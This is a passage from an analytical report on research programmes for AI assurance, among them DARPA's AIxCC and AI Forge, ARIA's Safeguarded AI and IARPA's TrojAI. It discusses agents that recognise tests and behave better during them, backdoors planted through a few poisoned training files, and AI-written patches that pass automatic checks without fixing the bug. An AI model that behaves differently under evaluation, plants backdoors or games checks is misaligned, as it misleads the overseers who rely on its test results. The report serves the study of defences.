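| Reliability of decisions, including unusual cases | Better than the best existing system's | Better than the best existing system's |
| Methods combined | At least one kind of learning and one of reasoning | At least two kinds of learning and one of reasoning |
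| Computing time | Polynomial growth when answering | Polynomial growth when answering and training |
| Training data needed | No target | Less than the best existing system needs |

Polynomial growth means that doubling the size of the problem multiplies the computing time by at most a roughly fixed factor, such as four or eight. With exponential growth, adding a single statement could double the computing time.

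Even a system that meets all these targets can be wrong if its proofs start from false premises. One of Grosof's examples is a military system with a built-in rule against choosing a target too close to a school bus. Logic can prove that a decision obeyed the rule, given where the buses are, but a learned component still has to recognise the buses. In DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), a prospective bidder asked how a system could offer assurance when its inputs were only probable. DARPA replied that conclusions should carry probabilities and information about them, such as upper and lower bounds. This could warn a commander that the evidence is weak, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the bounds may be wrong in conditions that the training data did not cover.

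Grosof's main example of success was a pilot project he had worked on, which checked compliance with a US banking regulation. It was about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual process it was compared with, and gave about a hundredth as many false alarms. However, banking regulations are already written rules, so the result is weak evidence that the approach will work on camera images.

CLARA's awards are small and quick. DARPA issued the call as a "Disruption Opportunity", and Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts* reports that every award would be an Other Transaction, a flexible agreement outside most federal contracting rules. Each team can receive at most $2 million over both phases. Bidders first sent an abstract with one page of technical content that answered three of Heilmeier's questions. In an amendment to the call, DARPA (2026) set 22 June as the expected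 start, a little over four months after the call was published, whereas GARD started about ten months after its BAA. If CLARA started on time, its teams were in their second three-month stage in October 2026, and the work will end in June 2028.

### Predicting when a model will fail

AIQ is based on the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system will be able to do, and when and why. DARPA stated in the call for proposals that no methods for giving such guarantees existed. The programme does not prescribe a way to build models.

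An ordinary test score doesn't show which kinds of problem a model can solve. Suppose a model gets 95 out of 100 multiplications right, and 95 of the problems were short and five were long. It may have made scattered mistakes, or it may have failed every long problem. An engineer who needs long multiplications could use the model only in the first case. An AIQ theory would succeed if it predicted before the test which kind of mistakes the model would make, and the prediction held for new problems.

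Teams in DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme work at three levels, the first of which is the individual problem, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA schedules AIQ Proposers Day*. NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* describes one group of teams that develops theory, another that develops evaluation methods and checks the theory at scale, and a government team that works with both. In December 2025, 19 months after DARPA announced the programme, the software company Kitware announced in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* that it had a $3.7 million contract for evaluation.

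The theory may take longer to develop than the programme lasts, as some of GARD's did, especially since AIQ also covers generative AI, such as chatbots. Even a sound prediction about ordinary use might not hold against an attacker. GovCon Wire reported that DARPA planned to work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This is an advantage because the institute publishes measurement standards and could plausibly use the results even if no company wanted to sell them.

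### A standing team for military systems

SABER is meant to set up an AI red team that can serve as a model for others. A red team attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses before an enemy does. This one is to assess autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within a few years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, manages the programme in the office that ran GARD, and presented it to bidders in March 2025. Language models are outside the programme's scope, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

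GARD mainly funded defences and tools to test them, whereas SABER is meant to leave behind a team that can do the testing. This suits the problem better in one respect, because a skilled team can learn new attacks as they appear. But an organisation other than DARPA will need to maintain the team permanently, and the public may learn little about what it finds, as with CDAO's tests.

### A contest with a scoreboard

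For AIxCC, DARPA mostly replaced research contracts with prizes. Teams built cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair software flaws without human help. The hypothesis was that recent AI, especially language models, had made this practical for the open-source software that hospitals, utilities and other essential services rely on. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health helped run the contest.

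Seven of the 42 teams in the semifinal became finalists, and DARPA awarded each $2 million (DARPA, 2024). In the final, their systems worked for about 143 hours on real programs into which the organisers had inserted flaws. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not simply reproduce the repair from its training data.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the scoring. Their group included researchers from Georgia Tech, part of the winning team, and from a company that coordinated the disclosure of flaws. A system could earn:

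- up to two points for an input that triggers a flaw, such as a file that crashes the program;
- up to six points for a patch that removes the flaw and leaves the program working;
- up to one point for judging whether a flaw report from another tool was correct;
- up to seven points for correctly linking these findings, with a penalty for a wrong link.

The first three were worth half as much by the deadline. Inaccurate submissions also reduced a team's score, though only slightly at first. A team with 50% accuracy on a challenge lost 6% of its points there, and one with 40% accuracy lost 13%.

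Finding software flaws is easier to score fairly than GARD's task, because a file that crashes a program proves that the flaw exists, however strong the evaluator is, while no set of tests can prove that a defence is robust. Patches share part of GARD's problem, since a patch may stop one harmful input and let another through. AIxCC's organisers therefore tested each patch against the triggering inputs from all seven teams.

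The systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63. DARPA's text still gives 68% as the share of discovered flaws that the teams repaired, but that share is 80% (43 of 54). In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% and repaired 25%. They clearly improved, though the rules, test programs and available language models had also changed.

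The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

To see how much of this was new, Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer, a program that feeds software varied inputs until something breaks. Under ideal conditions, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. The contestants found 22 that it missed, probably because they used language models, which can work out from a program's code what kind of file it takes as input. But Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system using only well-known techniques would have finished in the top three if it had worked reliably. Team Atlanta won by 392.8 points to 219.4, largely because its system kept running after those of its two closest rivals had stopped.

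They also gave two simple AI programs the triggering inputs and asked them to write patches. Of the patches that passed the automatic checks, reviewers rejected 38% from one program and 46% from the other. Some patches stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without fixing the mistake that caused it. A funder that pays for every patch that passes a test may therefore pay for many that a maintainer should refuse.

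### What the contest cost and released

The finalists spent $359,000 on computing in the scored round, including $82,000 on language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA put the cost of each successful task at about $152 and compared this favourably with the rewards that companies pay people for reporting flaws. That comparison is too generous, because $359,000 would cover about 2,400 successes at that price, and many of them must have concerned the same flaws. One finalist produced over 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw. The total spending comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 planted and real flaws that DARPA reported.

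That figure leaves out the cost of developing the systems. The semifinal awards came to $14 million, and the top three teams in the final won another $8.5 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their language models and gave technical support. Microsoft provided computing credits for the semifinal and shared its expertise with the organisers and teams.

Four of the seven systems became open source on the day of the results, and DARPA promised to release the other three, along with the challenges and the contest data. Some of the data was still unreleased when Zhang and colleagues wrote in early 2026.

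DARPA and its health counterpart then offered up to $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, which averages $10,000 per flaw.

Operators of essential services have been slower to take up the systems. Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Some did not understand how the software would work on their equipment, and others could not get permission to use it. The contest may have added to the difficulty, because its systems ran on large computing clusters and wrote reports for a scoring program, while a small software project needs something that runs on one machine and writes reports for people. Two Six similarly had to rewrite Armory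 before CDAO's testers could use it.

### How the designs differ

The contrast with GARD and Assured Autonomy is clearest in AIxCC and CLARA.

| Programme | Who sets the tests | What the tests use | Length | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | Government evaluator | Public data, simulations and some physical scenes | 4 years | Testbed, tools and papers, but apparently not the official scores |
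| Assured Autonomy | Teams that supply the vehicles | Simulators, then real vehicles | 4 years | Papers and some tools |
| AIxCC | Contest organisers | Real software, mostly with planted flaws | 2 years | Scores, all finalists' systems, challenges and data |
| CLARA | Research teams and an independent evaluator | Tasks and data that the teams propose, plus shared exercises | 2 years | Software and algorithms |

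CLARA gives its research teams the most influence over their own tests. Each team proposes a task, the data, and the existing system to beat, and the evaluator checks the results. The evaluator also writes problems for two hackathons, in which the teams combine one another's tools. When a bidder worried that teams would tailor their methods to the evaluator's problems, DARPA replied that the hackathons accounted for only part of one of the six measures.

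That reduces one risk but increases another, because a team can choose a task that suits its method or compare the method with a weak system. The evaluator has a say in which existing system counts as the best, which should help. The hackathons are a more independent test, but they pay only the winner, and the two prizes together can't exceed $60,000, or 3% of the maximum award.

CLARA, like GARD, separates roles. It has one technical area for new methods and another for a shared software library, and no organisation can win both, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. CLARA's rules on openness are stricter than GARD's. GARD's teams owned their software and DARPA mainly sought rights for government use, whereas CLARA's teams should release theirs as open source. DARPA also strongly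 prefers them to use public data, so that the other teams can see and reuse the results.

Two years is short for research that may need a new theory, because a team that spends its first year on an idea that fails has little time to try another. But a smaller commitment lets DARPA try more ideas for the same money, which makes sense if nobody knows which one will work.

### Which changes came from experience?

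DARPA gave earlier shortcomings as a reason for two of these programmes. It said of SABER that researchers had demonstrated attacks on AI mostly in laboratories, where they had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings, so the results might not show how well such attacks would work in military operations. That description fits many of GARD's planned tests, although DARPA was writing about the whole field. When DARPA launched ANSR, it wrote that high levels of autonomy remained elusive despite recent improvements in machine learning and assurance technologies. Assured Autonomy had worked on those technologies.

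The best-documented changes came within AIxCC, between the semifinal and the final. In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself, which penalised systems that were good at repairs but poor at searching. For the final, the organisers checked patches against every team's findings. They also let teams run their systems on ordinary cloud computers instead of in a tightly restricted environment, and held three unscored practice rounds. According to Zhang and colleagues, those rounds exposed problems in both the organisers' and the teams' software that would have caused failures in the final. GARD also had regular evaluations, but DARPA planned to use them to judge the teams.

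Other links to the earlier programmes are only inferences. AIQ's search for mathematical guarantees would be a natural response to GARD's record of defences that failed against better attacks, but DARPA's stated reason was the lack of methods for assessing AI's capabilities. CLARA's limits on time and money may come more from the funding scheme DARPA used than from lessons from longer programmes. Its focus on logic also reflects the career of its manager, Grosof, who had worked on rule-based systems for years and cited his own research in support of the approach.

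## How does AI Forge apply the model to frontier AI?

AI Forge began with an instruction from the White House, whereas most DARPA programmes begin with a manager who has found a problem. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led programme to advance AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA's partners in the plan were the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that evaluates advanced AI models for the government. DARPA quoted the instruction in *Critical AI Challenges for National Security*, the June 2026 report that set AI Forge's first research agenda.

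Interpretability is research into why a model behaves as it does. DARPA uses "control" to mean techniques that make AI systems reliably do what people intend and that let people correct or stop them. Adversarial robustness was GARD's subject, but the systems to protect now include language models and agents (AI systems that plan and take actions such as running programs or sending messages).

### How DARPA chose the problems

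In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. The 15 challenges in the June report, five for each subject, came largely from this workshop, and DARPA described them as a consensus.

Because likely users helped to choose the programme's problems, it should have less trouble finding someone to adopt the results. But DARPA's account of the workshop mentions no university researchers, although they are to do the work. Companies and agencies know which problems are delaying the use of AI, but they may be less likely to propose questions whose answers could delay it further, or questions too unfamiliar for a group of officials to agree on.

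DARPA justified the programme by arguing that private industry neglects research with no immediate commercial payoff. Marge (2026), the programme's manager, went further in *Frontier AI for National Security*, the slides from a conference talk, and said that the market would not solve these problems on its own.

The case for AI Forge funding this research is stronger for some of the challenges than for others. Few commercial customers need an agent that can work with files at several military classification levels without leaking information between them. But any company that sells agents has a strong reason to stop attackers from taking them over, and several frontier developers already employ interpretability researchers. In those two areas, AI Forge may pay for work that companies would have done anyway, unless the universities try different ideas or publish more of what they find.

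Military priorities also affected how DARPA framed the questions. One challenge concerns models that keep learning from new data after deployment. DARPA held that the benefits of such learning outweigh the risks, and asked researchers to make it secure. This may be right for a drone whose opponents change tactics every day. However, research should help determine how large the risk is, and a team that concluded the model should stop learning would not have met the challenge as written. In several other challenges, DARPA asked for safety measures that do not reduce a system's performance on its mission. GARD's experience suggests that these may be hard to find, since perceptual training, one of its broader defences, made models noticeably worse at ordinary images.

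### What three of the challenges involve

The control challenges include training models to ask for help when they are unsure, limiting what an agent can do, and intervening while it works. The last challenge concerns evaluation. DARPA wants test results that predict how an agent will perform in real use, so that the results can support an assurance case.

Most tests of agents score them on fixed tasks, which leave out much of the disorder of real operations. A capable agent may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The evaluator will measure a failure rate of about 0.1%, which is ten times too low. Running more tests of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but will not correct this error. Assured Autonomy did not have this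 problem, because a network that steers an aircraft along a runway does not detect that it is in a simulator and behave better as a result.

DARPA's proposed remedy is to change the test's conditions while it is running. If an agent is scheduling supply flights, for example, the tester might close an airfield halfway through or send two contradictory reports. By changing one thing at a time, the tester can learn what causes the agent to fail, and can keep producing situations that were not in its training data. DARPA also wants estimates of rare, catastrophic failures, and tests for deception and for goals that drift during a long task. The agent may still recognise that it is being tested. An evaluator could check for this by comparing its behaviour in tests with records of real use, but those records are available only after deployment.

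A second challenge concerns poisoned training data. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of data collected from across the internet, and wrote that a small, constant number of manipulated files can plant a backdoor, regardless of the training set's size. This is much worse for the defender than if the attacker needed a constant share of the data. If 500 files are enough and a filter catches 99% of the attacker's files, the attacker has to plant 50,000, which is 0.001% of a training set of five billion files.

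DARPA therefore asked for ways to limit the damage, including provable bounds on how much a suspect part of the data can influence a model. GARD's voting defences gave such bounds, but they require far too much computation for frontier models. Another possibility in the report is to test for a backdoor's effects on behaviour without finding the files that caused it. This takes less work, but the tester has to come across the trigger or something close to it.

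For the challenge on benchmarking, DARPA wants both common measures of how well a system performs under adaptive attack and repeatable tests. These aims conflict because the result of an adaptive attack depends on the skill of whoever designs it. GARD's tests had the same difficulty.

DARPA suggested borrowing ideas from cybersecurity, such as stress tests under stated limits. One way would be to fix the attackers' resources and let them choose their methods. An evaluator might give ten skilled teams the same access to a system, 100 hours each and 10,000 queries, and report how many broke it. Another evaluator could repeat the exercise with different teams.

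Even a perfect result would leave a lot of doubt. If each team has an independent chance q of success, the chance that all ten fail is

(1 − q)^10

The probability of ten failed attacks in a row stays above 5% until q reaches about 26%. So after ten failures, the next team could still have a one-in-four chance of breaking in. An official deciding whether to let the system handle secret intelligence would want many more attempts, but skilled attackers are scarce and expensive.

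DARPA set no numerical targets for any of the 15 challenges. This is understandable for problems that nobody yet knows how to measure, given that GARD's targets were sometimes impossible to meet. But it means the people who choose and judge the projects can hold a team to little beyond its own promises.

### From abstract to award

On 1 June 2026, DARPA asked universities to describe their expertise and gave them three weeks to reply. Each could send one response of up to eight pages, authorised by a senior administrator. According to CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, researchers there submitted information through an internal website, and a coordinating team decided what to include.

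DARPA received nearly 130 responses, which show that the programme has plenty of potential bidders. DARPA presented them as proof of urgent nationwide demand, but they are weak evidence of that, because a university could reply without committing to anything and might have missed a chance of funding by not replying.

GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that operates the programme's online platform, describes what happens next:

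1. Riverside Research, the organisation that administers the awards, sends a call for abstracts to the member universities.
2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. A governing council chooses some of the teams for a Pitch Day, where they present their proposals.
4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
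5. The teams work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council.

According to Marge, DARPA leads AI Forge's governing council, with NSF as co-leader. Unlike GARD, AI Forge has a council that oversees the projects and a contractor between the government and the universities.

The contractor is there partly for speed. DARPA asked universities in its June request, *AI Forge Program*, whether they had ever signed a government-funded subcontract within 30 days of winning it. It asked those that had not to explain which terms, such as restrictions on publication, had caused the delay. This is useful to know before choosing anyone, because a three-month negotiation does much more harm to a one-year project than to a four-year programme.

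The limit of one abstract per university also saves time, because the council has about 130 members and so can never receive more than about 130 abstracts. It gives small universities a better chance too. But it means that universities, rather than DARPA, make the first selection. The University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon University are both members, and each has many researchers who could lead a project. Someone at each has to choose one idea, and may prefer the safest or the one from the most senior professor. DARPA's discretion to back an unpopular idea is less useful if a university committee has already rejected that idea. Researchers can still join other universities' proposals without using up their own university's place.

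Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part, even as technical lead, but need approval before the pitch stage. All non-citizens, including permanent residents, must submit a justification and identity documents. These rules may keep a hostile government from placing someone inside a project. However, the research is unclassified and teams are expected to share their software, so the rules mostly protect the access that a team has during its year of work. They could also be a serious obstacle, because American university AI groups rely heavily on foreign students and staff. Some of the best-qualified people cannot lead a project, and a team may have to pitch while a central member is still waiting for approval.

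### What the companies give and get

Access to frontier models is AI Forge's main advantage over ordinary university research. Marge's diagram of the programme puts the companies on a scientific advisory board, and a separate board represents national-security interests. In the diagram, the forum's resources include computing power, company liaisons and credits for using frontier models. The benefits include intellectual property, early software releases, a talent pool and security clearances for facilities.

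In the first cycle, teams were to use models and computing power through the cloud. This access is enough for some of the challenges, such as tracing a failure back through a long series of actions using only the model's inputs and outputs.

Another challenge is to determine which of a model's internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress. This usually requires a researcher to read the numbers that pass between the model's layers, change some of them, and observe how the output changes. Ordinary commercial services do not allow this, so the companies would have to grant special access to their most valuable property, or the teams would have to use models whose weights are public. Those models can be very good, but a university needs only computing power to study them, not AI Forge's corporate partners. DARPA has promised access to frontier-scale models but has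 not said publicly how deep that access will go.

The companies' participation was still mostly planned when the programme opened. In June, DARPA referred to their "future participation" in the forum. GovSignals' list of participants on *About AI Forge* has 13 government sponsors and well over 100 universities, but no companies.

Companies that do take part may have a conflict of interest. On its web page for the programme, DARPA offers them a chance to help shape the infrastructure for verifying the next generation of AI. They helped to define the challenges, and Marge's diagram suggests that they will also help select projects. A company has little reason to favour a test that its own model would fail. For much the same reason, DARPA did not let research teams build the testbed in GARD. AI Forge has some protection because government officials make the final choice. The companies are also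 rivals, so they are unlikely to agree to rules that favour one of them, though they may still agree on tests that all of them can pass.

### How much money there is

Three figures have appeared for AI Forge, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" | The range DARPA expected for one project in June 2026 |
| $1.5 million | The most that one project could request in the first cycle, including salaries and overheads |
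| $40 million | The amount beside AI Forge's name in the Defense Department's October account of its agreement with NSF |

The first two figures are compatible because DARPA gave a range for the whole programme and then set a lower cap for the first cycle. That cap excludes most computing costs, which teams had to estimate separately and which had no fixed cap. A project that makes heavy use of frontier models could therefore cost far more than $1.5 million in total.

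The limit is fairly generous for a single year. The University of Southern California's GARD award averaged roughly $1.2 million a year, and CLARA's awards average at most $1 million.

The $40 million is harder to interpret because the department's release does not specify how many years it covers, how the two agencies will share the cost, or whether it includes computing. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, a Caribbean newspaper that carried the release, and MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission*, which dates the release to 8 October, both give the figure. If all of it went to projects at the first cycle's limit, it would pay for 26. If the council funded five such projects in each cycle and ran two cycles a year, the money would last about two years and eight months. Administration would shorten that, as would computing unless the companies donate it.

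For comparison, the same release promises $200 million from fiscal year 2028 for a network of laboratories that researchers can operate remotely.

### A new agenda before the first results

DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months, and the first revision came quickly. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* describes a second cycle with nine challenges instead of 15 and a fourth subject, AI assurance.

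| Subject | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes of a model's behaviour; failures over long tasks; automated explanations; explaining agents; evaluating AI for science | Predicting failures as they emerge; establishing what caused them |
| Control | Steerable models; records of where components came from; containing agents; intervening during operation; predictive evaluation | Enforcing authorised limits; checking steerability as objectives change; controlling AI that does research |
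| Adversarial robustness | Poisoned data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; models that keep learning; credible benchmarks | Withstanding adaptive attackers; keeping AI secure and available through attacks and disruption |
| Assurance | Not a separate subject | Checking scientific results that exceed human expertise; maintaining assurance over time |

Some of the changes are improvements. Fifteen challenges were a lot for a programme that expected to make several awards a year, since most would have gone without a project. The challenge on maintaining assurance over time is similar to what Assured Autonomy called continual assurance, but for much larger models. The challenge on AI that does research addresses a risk that the first list mentioned only as an application of containment.

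Benchmarking, predictive evaluation and poisoned data no longer have their own headings. The broader challenges may still cover them, but a team that wants to spend a year on measurement alone now has a less obvious place to apply. Losing that work would matter because every other part of the programme depends on being able to tell whether a method works.

The revision could not have drawn on the first cycle's results. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, gives 24 August 2026 as the first deadline, so no 12-month project could have finished before the next schedule was due on 23 October. In August, GovSignals counted no active projects and no published outcomes on *About AI Forge*, and DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards since. Frequent revision is useful for keeping up with new models and attacks, but for at least the first year it cannot reflect results from AI Forge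 projects.

The second cycle's page also gives CAISI a new name, CAISSI, which NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms. The likely reason is an order President Trump signed on 29 September, which directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence*. Researchers normally keep the term for hypothetical machines far more capable than people, but TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the order applies it to the same technologies as before. The new name is therefore not evidence of a change in AI Forge's aims.

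CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and helps write guidelines and standards. If an AI Forge team invents a better test, CAISSI could use it on frontier models without waiting for a company to adopt it.

### What a team can do in a year

Marge contrasted AI Forge's six-month cycles with government procurement that takes years. Speed helps because a defence designed for this year's models may be obsolete before a four-year programme ends. One-year awards also limit the loss if an idea fails, and let the council move money to new problems without cancelling contracts.

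But a year is short for a university. A professor who wins an award may need several months to hire a postdoctoral researcher, and a doctoral student needs funding for much longer than the project lasts. The lead researcher has to contribute only 20% of their time. Teams that already have the staff, the software and some early results are best placed to succeed. AI Forge may therefore speed up existing research more than it starts new lines of work.

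A one-year project is also a poor fit for theory. Theorists took seven years to answer one of the questions that GARD's researchers had raised. A team can bring a revised idea to a later cycle, but the idea must match the challenges published for that cycle. A project that starts in early 2027 will end in early 2028, and by then DARPA should have changed the list of challenges at least twice more. Researchers who expect these changes will tend to choose problems they can finish in a year.

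DARPA could correct for this by giving the best teams a second award on the same problem. The published process does not include one.

GovSignals' *About AI Forge* asks teams to use permissive open-source licences, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. This is more open than GARD's rules, and probably much more open than SABER's military red-teaming will be. However, a software licence does not cover the council's judgement of the results. The process ends with a demonstration to the council, and the published steps include no test by an independent evaluator. A demonstration shows that a method can work under conditions the team has prepared. Unless the council also publishes how the methods, including those that failed, performed on problems the teams had not seen, outsiders will find AI Forge's defences as hard to judge as GARD's.

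## What happened when other funders used a similar model for AI safety?

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began work in 2023. The UK government modelled it partly on DARPA but gave it no military mission. ARIA appoints programme directors for a few years and lets them choose a problem and direct the money. One of its first programmes, the £59 million Safeguarded AI, aimed to prove that an AI system would act safely in the physical world, a goal close to Assured Autonomy's.

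### Safeguarded AI's original plan

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", designed the programme and was its first director. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, argued that the usual tests of advanced models give little assurance when they find nothing wrong. Evaluators can put only a finite number of questions to a model, and skilled attackers can't try everything that the public will try. He wanted a guarantee about every situation in a defined set:

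for every C in I, Pr(harm when the system operates in C) ≤ p

Here I is the set of plausible starting conditions, which may be infinite, and p is the highest acceptable probability of harm. The guarantee needs three things:

- A world model is a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the AI will act, such as a power grid and the weather that affects it.
- A specification defines harm and sets the limit p.
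- A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

Frontier models would help experts write the world model and would search for the proof. Nobody would have to trust the model that found the proof, because it would also have to supply a certificate, a record detailed enough for a simple program to check. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding one, just as confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication but finding those two factors takes longer. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper" because an AI system could go into use only if its proof passed.

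One of his example specifications requires the AI to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If an AI controls a power grid during a storm, a blackout it causes by rerouting power counts against it, but one the storm would have caused anyway does not. An AI that never acts would meet this requirement, so the programme also had to show that its systems performed better than existing ones.

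The proof covers only what is in the world model. If the model leaves out ice on power lines, a controller with a valid proof could still black out a city. The Stanford proof about taxiing aircraft had the same limitation, because it applied only to images that its generator could produce. To address this, Dalrymple proposed that people audit the world models and that monitors look for signs that reality differed from them. He also preferred problems that experts already understood and that were difficult mainly because they had many interacting parts. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes open-ended conversation, one of the main uses of frontier models.

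He divided the work into three technical areas, each of which was meant to disprove a common objection.

| Technical area | Objection | Planned funding |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding (theory, software and interfaces) | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | Up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory; £14.2 million for software and interfaces |
| Machine learning | An AI that provably met a specification would not be competitive | £18 million for one organisation |
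| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | Nine teams in the first phase |

The figures for scaffolding come from two notices to bidders, Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). The £18 million figure comes from ARIA's call for proposals (2025), and the number of application teams comes from the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

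Dalrymple gave himself more freedom to redirect the work than GARD's managers had. He expected to change the theorists' problems every quarter, or even every month. He set the theorists no numerical targets and planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work. After comments on the first version of the thesis, he moved the call for applications from last place to second, so that likely users could state their needs before other teams had built the tools. Nobody had collected users' needs this early for GARD, which is partly why Two Six had to rewrite Armory for the Defense Department.

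### Why ARIA changed direction

ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids for the £18 million, and let others apply too. The deadline for bids was 1 October 2025, but ARIA then cancelled the competition.

Dalrymple described the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). For a year, every new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities that the £18 million was supposed to develop, and he told two colleagues that he would probably not choose a winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards.

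Few public funders could drop almost a third of a programme's budget so quickly. The speed probably saved money, since a single large grant would have been hard to redirect a year later. But it wasted the bidders' effort, and part of the reasoning is questionable. Frontier developers have strong commercial reasons to make models better at programming and mathematics, so ARIA could expect help with writing world models and finding proofs. They have less reason to train control systems to be easy to verify, which was also part of the cancelled work. The objection that such systems would not be competitive therefore remains largely untested.

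Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, later succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser. This handover probably lost less unwritten knowledge than one to an outsider would have. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis published in May 2026, Ammann gave a second reason for the change. Dalrymple had hoped that countries would agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, if the approach proved feasible within 15 years and preserved more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Ammann now considered timely agreement less likely and wanted to make society more resilient instead.

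ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for formal verification. It also turned to cybersecurity and dropped the planned second phase of applications in areas such as power grids, though existing projects could finish. On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA says it is backing eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. One target is code that runs on millions of Android devices.

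ARIA's May 2026 call separated builders from attackers, as GARD separated research from evaluation. It offered £2.5–3.5 million to each team building software and £2–3 million to a team trying to break it, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). In September, ARIA opened another call, with applications reviewed every quarter. The winners will work in eight-week cycles, and the attackers will test each system.

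HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, is a good precedent for this work. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter. But proofs have taken a lot of expert labour, and the labour grows quickly with the size of the software. AI may reduce that labour. Requiring a proof also makes it hard for AI to get incorrect code accepted, because a proof has to cover every case, whereas incorrect code can pass a set of tests.

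Cybersecurity is a more promising subject for proof than the original subject because engineers can often write down what secure software must do. For example, a firewall must block every message that its rules forbid. Assured Autonomy's verifiers also worked best on components with simple, well-defined inputs. But the new projects mostly set out to prove things about software that AI helps to write, rather than about the AI, so they could succeed completely without showing that a gatekeeper for a capable AI agent is possible.

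The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann lists the upkeep of its open-source tools among the unanswered questions, a problem Armory ran into after GARD.

### TrojAI's hidden tests

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds high-risk research for US intelligence agencies. It announced TrojAI in February 2019, the same month DARPA published GARD's BAA, and began the work in 2020. Agencies often obtain models from companies or public websites and can't inspect the training data, so IARPA wanted software that could detect a trojan, the programme's name for a backdoor, in a finished model before anyone used it (IARPA, *TrojAI*, 2024).

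NIST ran the tests. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe how each round worked:

1. The testers trained many models, some clean and some with trojans, and published part of the collection for teams to practise on.
2. Each team packaged its detector in a container and uploaded it.
3. NIST ran the detector on models that the teams had never seen, on a machine with no internet connection.
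4. A public leaderboard showed the scores.

Researchers outside the programme could also enter. Nobody could adjust a detector by hand during the test or inspect the hidden models to work out the answers. This made the tests stricter than researchers' usual evaluations of their own methods. The results were also public, unlike GARD's official scores.

The rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and moved on to models that process language, detect malicious files, or learn by trial and error. The first round on large language models came in 2024. In its final year, the programme also tested ways of removing trojans.

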